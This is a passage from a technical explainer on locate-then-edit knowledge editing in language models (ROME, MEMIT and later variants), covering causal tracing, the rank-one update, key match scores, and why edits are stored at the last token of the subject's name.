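# Why edits to a language model's facts depend on the last token of the subject's name

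## How a fact edit is written and when it takes effect

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining it. A model's facts are only as current as its training text, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is very expensive. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and someone wants it to answer "Paris". The edited model should still answer "Paris" when the prompt is reworded, and its answers about everything else should stay the same.

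Locate-then-edit methods find where in the network a model recalls a fact, then rewrite the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and many of the same researchers extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT. Both methods tie the new fact to a single internal activation, collected at the last token of the subject's name. The model recalls the new fact in a later text only if that text produces a similar activation.

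### Tokens, attention and the MLP layer as a table

A GPT-type language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Meng and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 48 layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector. Attention adds information only from the token itself and the tokens to its left. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network) adds something that depends only on that token's vector. After any layer, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and all the contributions so far, a running sum called the residual stream. The prediction comes from the final vector of the last token.

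Because of the left-to-right rule, the vector at the end of "Needle" in the Space Needle sentence can hold information about the words up to that point but none about "is located in the city of". The words after the subject don't change that vector. For the model to output "Seattle" after "of", attention at later tokens has to copy information from the subject.

Inside the MLP, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the token's vector into a longer vector, the key k. A second matrix W multiplies the key, and the product Wk is the layer's output, or value. (These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.) Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s in which a matrix acts as a lookup table, returning a stored value when it receives the matching key. Unlike an ordinary lookup table, a matrix returns something for every key, and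 a key halfway between two others gets a value halfway between theirs. An edit to W that changes the value for one key therefore also changes the values for similar keys.

### The usual tests

Editing methods represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit replaces o with a new object o∗. Three tests have become standard. Efficacy measures whether the prompt used for the edit now leads to o∗. The paraphrase score measures the same for reworded prompts. Specificity measures whether facts about other subjects stay the same. Most studies use two sets of prompts for these tests.

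The older set is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering collection of true facts. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rephrased question about the launch date of the Panzer 58, and an unrelated question on a random topic. An edit succeeds when the right answer becomes the model's top prediction. GPT-2 XL already does this on 22.2% of the questions without any edit, so part of the test is easy. The unrelated question is a weak check for damage, because a random fact is rarely closely related to the edited one. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, every editor, good or bad, scored between 23% and 25% on it.

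CounterFact is meant to be a harder test than zsRE. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false fact to which the unedited model gives a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two paraphrases ("Gazi University is headquartered in") and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, such as the Turkish Historical Society. An imprecise edit would be most likely to change the answers for these subjects to Glasgow too. The efficacy and paraphrase scores count how often the new object, o∗, is more probable than the old one, and the neighbourhood score counts how often the old object is more probable. This criterion is more lenient than zsRE's, since a model can pass even when its top prediction is some third word.

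CounterFact's paraphrases reword the relation but keep the subject's name exactly the same. Meng and colleagues made them by putting one name into several sentence templates for the same relation. A high paraphrase score is therefore good evidence that an edit still works when the words around the name change, but it is no evidence that the edit works when the text refers to the subject by a nickname, a translated name or "it".

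### ROME in three steps

ROME takes a triple (subject, relation, new object), a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, and a layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose the middle MLP layers at the last subject token using causal tracing, which restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of a lost answer this recovers. In GPT-2 XL, they edit layer 18.

The first step computes the stored key k∗. They run the model on short texts that end with the subject, read off the key at the edited layer and the last subject token, and average:

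k∗ = (1/N) · Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here xⱼ is a random prefix that the model itself generates, and k(xⱼ + s) is the key at the end of the subject after that prefix. The keys are averaged because the text before a name shifts the key a little. The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix on implementation describes 20, half with 5 tokens and half with 10. The difference seems not to matter much. The overall CounterFact score, a harmonic mean of the three tests, was 86.1 without prefixes, 89.2 with them, and 89.3 when longer prefixes were added. Averaging therefore accounts for only about three points of ROME's score.

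These texts stop at the subject, so the relation doesn't affect the key. A relation that comes after the name couldn't affect it anyway. Two edits about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters, therefore have practically the same key, and a method that writes them one after the other has to store two values under it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies this collision. Because the key doesn't depend on the relation, a ROME edit about the Space Needle also changes the layer's output for every sentence about it, including those about its height or architect.

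The second step finds the target value v∗, the output the layer should produce when it receives k∗. Without changing the model's weights, gradient descent searches for a vector z that makes the model predict o∗ after the prompt (again behind the random prefixes) when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second loss term penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. Meng and colleagues call the failure this guards against essence drift. One of their edits, which credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, led GPT-2 XL to describe the game as something like office software. The search stops after 20 steps, or earlier if the total loss falls to 0.05. Neither term can be negative, so stopping early implies an average probability for o∗ of about 95% or higher.

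In the third step they write the pair (k∗, v∗) into the matrix. The new matrix Ŵ should return v∗ for k∗ exactly, and should otherwise disturb the existing associations as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

The columns of K are the keys the layer already handles and the columns of V are their values. Nobody has a list of these, but the solution requires only the matrix C = KKᵀ, a summary of which directions keys usually take. Meng and colleagues estimate it, up to a scale factor that cancels, from 100,000 keys collected at every token of sampled Wikipedia articles. If W was the best least-squares fit before the edit, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtract the first equation from the second and multiply by C⁻¹:

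Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The requirement Ŵk∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ is a row vector, so their product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. The assumption that pretraining left W as a perfect least-squares fit is an idealisation. It affects how much the edit disturbs other facts, but Ŵk∗ = v∗ holds even if the assumption is false.

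On CounterFact the results were much better than those of ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which teaches the new fact and ruins the neighbours:

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
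| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The edits also affect text the model generates freely. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model continued a sentence about what is across from the tower by naming St. Peter's Basilica. But an edit does not change the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

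Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, kept the address and changed the way of writing to it. MEMIT edits a run of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact it first finds the change to the residual stream at the last subject token, measured at the top layer of that run, which would make the model output o∗. It then goes through the layers from the bottom up, and each takes an equal part of whatever change is still missing. Within a layer it writes all the facts at once, with

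Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the output changes they ought to receive, and C₀ is the summary of ordinary keys, which a constant weights against the new ones. The exact constraint is gone, so MEMIT approximates each target where ROME hits its one target exactly. In return it scales. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 96.7% and the paraphrase score 89.7%, whereas 10,000 ROME edits one after another left efficacy at 21.0% and accuracy on unrelated questions at 0.9%.

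### The match score

What does a finished edit do to a text that produces some other key? Multiply the new matrix by an arbitrary key k and put in the formula for Λ:

Ŵk = Wk + (v∗ − Wk∗) · m(k), where m(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the full change the edit was meant to make. The edit's only effect is to add this vector, multiplied by the match score m(k), to the layer's output for each key k. The stored key scores 1 and receives the full change, a key that scores 0 is unaffected, and every other key receives the vector scaled by its score.

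The model uses the same matrix W at every position in every text, so the edited layer in effect computes this score, m, at each token. It does not separately check whether the text is about the Space Needle. The edit takes effect at any token where m is large and does almost nothing where m is near zero. If m were exactly zero at every token of a text, a ROME-edited model would give exactly the same output as the original.

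The score is linear in k, so unlike a cosine similarity it scales with the key's length, and a key that points the same way as k∗ but is twice as long scores 2. Linearity also means that the scores of the individual keys averaged to make k∗ themselves average exactly 1, with some above and some below. The score can be negative, in which case the edit pushes the output away from the new fact. For ROME, one can calculate the score on the unedited model, because the edit doesn't change the lower layers or the first MLP matrix, which produce the key. But MEMIT's changes to lower layers shift the keys in higher ones, so it collects the keys afresh before each layer's update. With a single fact, each MEMIT layer follows the same formula except that the denominator becomes 1 + k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗, so even the stored key gets a little less than the full change.

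Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same ratio in *Knowledge in Superposition* while studying how repeated edits damage a model. After n edits, the output for a given key has moved by the sum of n changes, each scaled by its own match score, so even small scores add up. They computed the ratio for all pairs among 128 facts from CounterFact, in eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values between different subjects were near 0, which is why an edit to one subject mostly leaves the others unchanged. The values clustered more tightly around 0 in larger models.

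There were exceptions in the first layer of four models, where "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" scored above 0.95 against each other. In GPT-J the pair reached 1.00, as did "Windows 8.1" with "Mac OS X 10.1". An edit to that layer about one name would apply almost in full to the other. Hu and colleagues attribute this to related content (both men are native speakers of Russian). But the names in each pair end in the same characters, and attention has run only once before the first layer's MLP, so the key there may reflect little more than the final token. That seems at least as natural an explanation. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where attention has had more chances to bring in the rest of the name.

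### A worked example with invented numbers

Real keys have thousands of components, but the made-up keys in this example have three. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula, and the stored key for some subject is k∗ = (2, 1, 0). The denominator is then 2² + 1² + 0² = 5.

| Text | Key k | k∗ᵀk | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored key itself | (2, 1, 0) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
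| A reworded prompt with the same name | (1.9, 1.1, 0.2) | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| An alias (another name for the subject) | (1, 1, 1.5) | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| A very unlike alias | (0.2, 0.1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The reworded prompt gets almost all of the edit, but the dissimilar alias gets a tenth of it. The model will most likely keep answering as before to prompts that use the alias, even though a human reader would take both names to mean the same thing.

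With a realistic C, the match score can be quite different. Directions in which ordinary keys hardly vary have small entries in C and therefore large ones in C⁻¹, so small differences in those directions count heavily. In the same invented setting, suppose C is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0.01, k∗ is (2, 1, 0.1), and a reworded prompt has the key (1.9, 1.1, −0.1). The two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the prompt would score 0.98 under the identity matrix. With this C it scores (3.8 + 1.1 − 1) / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.65. High cosine similarity between two keys therefore doesn't guarantee a high match score.

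Liu and colleagues phrased one fact as a statement, a question and an instruction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys had cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92, against about 0.04 for different subjects. Yet the part of the output that comes from the edit moved by an average of 26.1 units between the statement and the other forms, compared with 17.4 when the identity matrix replaced C. They conclude that C does more harm than good, because keys of different subjects are almost perpendicular anyway. I would not generalise this too quickly from a handful of models, because Hu and colleagues found no such tendency towards perpendicular keys in the last layer of two Llama models until they corrected the raw keys for C. Both groups may be right about the layers they examined.

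### Why a partial score may or may not change the answer

At a match score of 0.60, the edit adds 60% of a vector and later layers process the result. The top prediction then either changes or stays the same, so the score doesn't mean that the model gives the new answer 60% of the time. The score needed to change the prediction varies from edit to edit. ROME's target value is often stronger than necessary, because the search for v∗ continues until o∗ is close to certain, and a smaller addition may be enough to make o∗ the top prediction. An even smaller addition may be enough under CounterFact's scoring, which only requires o∗ to become more probable than the old object.

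Liu and colleagues turn this slack into a number. Their tolerance radius R is the largest amount of random noise one can add to the target value while the model still gives the new answer in at least about 90% of cases. They compare it with the deviation D, the difference between what the edit adds for the original prompt and what it adds for another one. For a single ROME edit, the formula for the match score gives D directly:

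D = |1 − m(k)| · ‖v∗ − Wk∗‖

Under their condition for success, D ≤ R, the match score must be at least 1 − R/‖v∗ − Wk∗‖. If the full change has length 40, the invented alias that scored 0.60 falls short by 16, so the new answer should appear with a tolerance of 20 but not with a tolerance of 10.

In their measurements, the tolerance depended on the kind of edit. A fact on its own had an average radius of 92.9, well above the average deviation of 26.1. When one target value had to serve several relations of the same subject, the radius shrank to 23.3, just below the average deviation, and such edits often failed on questions and instructions even though they succeeded on the original statement.

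The criterion is rough. A partial match always errs back towards the old output, and this could well be more damaging than random noise, which points in all directions. D also omits the variation in the unedited output Wk between prompts, which means the same push starts from a different place. This second omission could be large for an alias, whose key may be far from k∗.

The depth of the edited layer also matters. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares the subject's key in the original and rephrased prompts for 500 edits at every layer from 5 to 25. It attributes ROME's poor generalisation at higher layers to drift between the two keys, which is consistent with the key taking in more of its context at each attention layer.

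Even a perfect match only puts a vector at the subject's last token. The answer appears several tokens later, so attention has to carry the information there. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT edits take effect at this step, because the edited output draws an unusual amount of attention and overrides the old fact, which is still in the weights. When the researchers applied one shared mask that blocks part of the network during the edit, ROME could not bypass it and its efficacy dropped. If this explanation is right, two texts with the same match score can still give different answers, depending on how strongly attention at the end of the sentence draws on the subject.

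### Someone has to mark the subject

ROME cannot begin an edit until the subject is marked in the prompt, because it collects its key at the subject's last token and the algorithm does not find that token itself. A CounterFact record marks the subject by supplying the prompt as "The headquarters of {} is in" along with the entity "Gazi University", which replaces the braces.

People still use these methods this way in 2026. Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PERSONAEDIT*, used ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit (a later relative of MEMIT that restricts the update to protect existing knowledge) to write individual people's survey answers into a model. Survey questions have no obvious subject, so they had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, pick one. They told it to choose a continuous span that appears word for word in the question and not to choose pronouns such as "I" and "you". For a question about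 how much the respondent worries about being the victim of a terrorist attack, it picked "victim of a terrorist attack". Other spans it picked, such as "now smoke cigarettes" and "treated unfairly because of your gender", are hardly subjects in the sense of a fact triple, but the edit is still placed at their last token.

On Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT raised accuracy on the edited questions from about 40% to 90%, but accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 41% to 65%. Gemini wrote those paraphrases as well. It was told to rephrase each question in natural, conversational language, but not to keep the chosen span. Some of the 25-point gap may come from paraphrases that no longer contain that span, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

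## Evidence for writing at the last subject token, and the exceptions

Meng and colleagues chose the last subject token as the place for ROME's edits based on causal tracing, an experiment on unedited models. They then tested this choice more directly by editing at every position in the prompt and comparing the results.

### Causal tracing, run by run

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save every token's vector after every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which obscures which building the sentence is about and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the probability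 of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried much of the information needed to predict it.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with noise three times as large as the normal spread of token embeddings. The right answer's average probability fell from 27.0% in the clean run to about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

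Restoring a vector at the end of the prompt in the last layers brings most of this back, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from there. More surprisingly, there was a second site in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring the vector there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. However, the paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at this site, which would be a recovery of about 6.5 points, so the true share may be closer to a third. The best layer varies from fact to fact, and when it was chosen separately for each one, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5%, a recovery of 11 points.

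Each vector is a running sum, so this doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs supplied the useful part. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the experiment restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. This is the main reason ROME edits an MLP, although it edits only one layer and the 6.6 points came from restoring ten.

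They also tested whether the MLPs help recall the fact or only pass information along. They restored a clean vector at the last subject token but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention produced no such change. This suggests that a low-layer vector identifies the subject and the middle-layer MLPs then add information about it.

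Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, to test whether the method favours the last subject token because it is the last token that receives noise. The effects shrank somewhat, but the peak stayed at the last subject token. Other kinds of noise gave similar results as long as the noise was strong enough to damage the prediction.

### The same test on other models

The traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) resembled those of GPT-2 XL. The effects concentrated at the last subject token, where the MLPs had a large role, and attention dominated at the end of the prompt. The main difference was that attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers may have to collect the pieces of a name in just one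 or two of them. The second explanation seems weak for GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers to GPT-2 XL's 48.

Tracing newer models has mostly pointed to the same token. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the traces on Gemma-2-2B and uses them to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traces LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and finds the main effect in both in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen, early attention also makes a smaller contribution.

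There is less agreement about which component matters most at that token. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 correctly completed facts in each of 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, restoring the earliest attention layers had a larger effect than restoring the MLPs. Their checks of this result were not entirely consistent. Freezing those attention layers at corrupted values hardly reduced the effect, but setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token did point to early attention.

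The DeepSeek model is a distilled version of Qwen, so this is probably one exceptional family, not two. Early attention in these models may mainly gather the parts of the name, in which case the facts could still come from the MLPs. Either way, the disagreement is about what happens at the last subject token, and is no reason to prefer a different token.

### Editing at every layer and token

Tracing shows which vectors matter when an unedited model recalls a fact, but the same place may not be the best one to edit. Meng and colleagues therefore tested ROME edits to GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token, taking the key from the chosen token each time. They measured how well the edits generalised to paraphrases and how well they left neighbouring subjects unchanged.

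Edits at the last subject token did best, and both measures peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, close to layer 17, where the MLP traces peaked. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, damaged other facts, or both. ROME's GPT-2 XL scores in the earlier CounterFact table come from edits at layer 18 and the last subject token.

The match score may explain why edits at other tokens fail. The key at "Space" is the same whether "Needle" or "Shuttle" comes next, so an edit stored there would apply to both. At a token after the subject, the key also depends on the words of the relation, so an edit stored there might not apply when those words are paraphrased.

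### Choosing the layer is a separate question

The sweep and the traces agree on average, but they may disagree about individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and editing each one with ROME at nine layers. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, but many facts had their strongest traces in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

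If a fact is easiest to change where the model holds it, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with strong traces at layer 6. They didn't. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score (how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability the edit achieves) was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then predicted the rewrite score with regressions:

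| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than the difference between layer 28 and the rest. It doesn't show that the layer has to be chosen with great care. The similar scores at the other layers also left very little variance for tracing to explain. The result for paraphrases is more informative. The edited layer explained 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

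The finding held up in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE questions and with other editors. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The task that best matched causal tracing forces the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, but even there, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more variance than the layer alone. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override the contributions of many others, since the residual stream sums the layers' outputs. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

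A single trace is also weak evidence of which layer stores a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, reports traces for three prompts that all lead to "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The strongest layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so under left-to-right attention their vectors up to "Tower" are identical in the clean run. The shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from the later words or the random noise, not from a difference in how the model processed the name.

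These results weaken the case for using causal tracing to choose a layer, but they have little bearing on the choice of token. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, and they note that ROME performs better on average when it edits at that token. They add that a fact-by-fact analysis of tokens, like the one they ran for layers, would be stronger evidence.

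### Why the last token of the name

The usual explanation is that attention runs left to right, so the last subject token is the first position whose vector can depend on the whole name. Later tokens' vectors can depend on it too, but they also have to represent the rest of the sentence.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give a three-step account of what the model does at the last subject token and afterwards. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completes correctly.

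1. Early MLP layers fill the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation travels from the other words to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention at the end of the prompt uses the relation to pick the right attribute out of the subject's vector.

For the first step, Geva and colleagues treated the vector at each position as if it were the model's final output, which gave a ranking of vocabulary words. In GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, much higher than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%,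 while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that the ranking is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

Attention-blocking experiments tested the other steps. When the end of the prompt could not attend to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the end of the prompt before the subject's attributes do. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in the attention output at the end of the prompt in at least one layer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute.

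In the experiment most relevant to ROME, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the prompt to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived when the last subject token was the one left open, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when that token was blocked. ROME therefore adds its vector at the token that later attention normally reads from.

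Left-to-right attention can't be the whole explanation, though. Park and Jo also studied masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order and let every token attend to the entire text. The first token of a name can therefore attend to the rest of the name, so the last token should have no special advantage. Yet traces of two such models, LLaDA and Dream, still peaked in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, although more weakly than in ordinary models. Park and Jo also used MEMIT to write 500 facts at once at each of four positions. The edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and did much worse at positions after the subject.

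The explanation predicts the strong result at the first token, because these models can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The remaining advantage of the last token is harder to explain. Dream may have inherited it from Qwen2.5, whose weights it started from, but LLaDA was trained from scratch with bidirectional attention.

### Names whose last token does not decide

Meng and colleagues also publish traces of individual facts, and some are quite different from the average. To name the developer of NTFS, GPT-2 XL depends, as expected, on the MLPs at the final letter. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and "Media Player" contributes little to the answer "Microsoft". The model's prediction that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson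 died, the model relies mainly on "Madame".

In other cases no token in the name stands out. For example, when prompted for the instrument a performer plays, the model seems to guess the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt. The paper presents these traces as examples and doesn't count such cases, so it is unclear how common they are.

An early word in a subject's name could determine the answer through attention heads like those Geva and colleagues examined. In 30.2% of the cases in which attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head already linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer. One head linked "iPod" in "iPod Classic" to "Apple". A similar link from "Windows" to "Microsoft" would give the right developer for almost any Windows product, even if the model had stored nothing about Media Player in particular. "Madame" probably works in a similar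 way, as a hint that the person was French. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested the exceptional names for such heads.

ROME writes at the last subject token even for these exceptions, so an edit to the developer of Windows Media Player goes to "Player". The edit will probably still work on its own prompt, because ROME searches for its target value using the whole prompt and can make up for whatever "Windows" contributes. ROME's efficacy was 100.0% over 7,500 CounterFact records, so almost none of those edits can have failed on their own prompts. Hase and colleagues also repeated their analysis with tracing effects measured only at the last subject token, and these did not predict edit success either. Facts with a weak trace at that token were apparently about as easy to edit as the rest.

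The more likely weakness is that the old answer remains available at the earlier word. The key at "Windows" should differ from the key stored for "Player", so the edit leaves the information at "Windows" mostly unchanged. A sentence that leads the model to attend more to "Windows" could bring "Microsoft" back. ROME's 96.4% paraphrase score suggests that this is rare in short prompts that contain the full name, but CounterFact has no separate score for names like these. A direct test would group subjects by which token matters most in the trace and compare the groups' paraphrase scores.

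Moving the edit to the decisive word would probably make things worse. If the preceding text is the same, the key at "Windows" is the same in "Windows Media Player" and "Windows Defender", so an edit there would reassign both products to the new developer. The last subject token can therefore be the better place to edit, even when the model recalls the fact from an earlier word, because the key there distinguishes the subject from others that share its first word.

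## Where the subject stands in the sentence

The key at the last subject token depends on the name and on everything to the left of it. The position of the name in the sentence therefore determines which other words can affect the key. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the capital of France, and its tokenizer treats "France" as a single token:

| Text | What "France" can attend to |
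|---|---|
| "He said that France has as its capital" | "He said that" and itself |
| "The capital of France is" | "The capital of" and itself |
| "France has as its capital", with nothing before it | only itself |

In the first text, the key can't contain anything about the relation, because "has as its capital" comes after the name. (*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) points out that this limit doesn't apply to models that read in both directions.) In the second, attention in the lower layers can bring "The capital of" into the vector from which the MLP computes its key. In the third, the key is the same in every text that starts with "France" and very different from the name's keys anywhere else.

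### Subject first: one key for many facts

When the name comes first, all facts about France share one key, and ROME and MEMIT both handle this badly. After a second ROME edit, the layer returns exactly the second target value for that key, and no term in the search for that value rewards keeping the first new fact. MEMIT writes a whole batch at once, so it can only store a compromise. If n facts share the key k and fact j needs the output change rⱼ, MEMIT's formula reduces to

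Δk = (na / (1 + na)) · r̄, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

and r̄ is the average of the n changes. When na is large, the fraction is close to 1 and the layer simply adds the average. Each fact gets 1/n of its own change, mixed with an equal share of every other fact's. The other shares probably don't help much. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients that different relations of one subject produce during the search for a target value, and found them almost perpendicular, with average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.08.

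Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured how much damage this does. They took 100 relations that apply to people, such as father or doctoral advisor, and built two sets of 100 false facts. In one set every fact is about John Smith. The other set has the same relations and objects, but a different person for each fact. All the edits put the subject first, as in "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama". With different people, MEMIT's success hardly changed as the batch grew to 100 facts. With John Smith it dropped sharply at a batch of only two, and it was below 50% at ten. These are the success rates for 100 facts:

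| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, John Smith only | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Fine-tuning, which has no stored key, performed about the same on both sets, so the John Smith facts aren't harder in themselves. MEMIT left 98% to 100% of unrelated facts intact when all the edits were about John Smith, compared with 82% to 93% for the other set. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits barely took effect. The formula above supports this interpretation, since the average of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each of them.

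MEMIT-Merge searches for a single target value that works for all the facts about a subject at once. Its success rate stayed above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's had fallen to about 50%. At 100 facts it reached only 51% to 71%, perhaps because one vector then has to supply 100 different answers and later attention has to pick the right one.

The collision also occurs when the edits come one after another. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called S2RKE, with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. CounterFact has only 1.1 per subject, so tests on it would hardly ever have revealed the problem. In sequences of edits made with ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT), the first edit scored much lower when the last one was about the same subject than when it wasn't. In a further test of MEMIT on GPT-J,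 the keys of two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first fact was much less likely to survive than when the second was about a different subject.

The damage from editing a subject more than once seems to be limited to that subject. When Duan and colleagues kept the total number of edits fixed but made two or three to each subject, efficacy and paraphrase scores fell, while scores for neighbouring subjects and general text prediction didn't change.

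The missing relation isn't purely a defect, though, since it also lets an edit survive a rewording of whatever follows the name.

### Relation first: the key can take in other words

In "The capital of France is", the key at "France" can depend on "The capital of". Whether the stored key does depends on the implementation. It doesn't in the formula of Meng and colleagues, who read the key from texts consisting of a random prefix and the bare name. But Dong and colleagues describe MEMIT's key as depending on the subject and the part of the sentence before it, and Duan and colleagues write the formula with p, the usual symbol for the prompt, in place of the subject. The two versions give practically the same key for a subject-first prompt but can give different keys for a relation-first prompt.

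Dong and colleagues measured how far the relation moves the key in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the average Euclidean distance between the keys of different facts:

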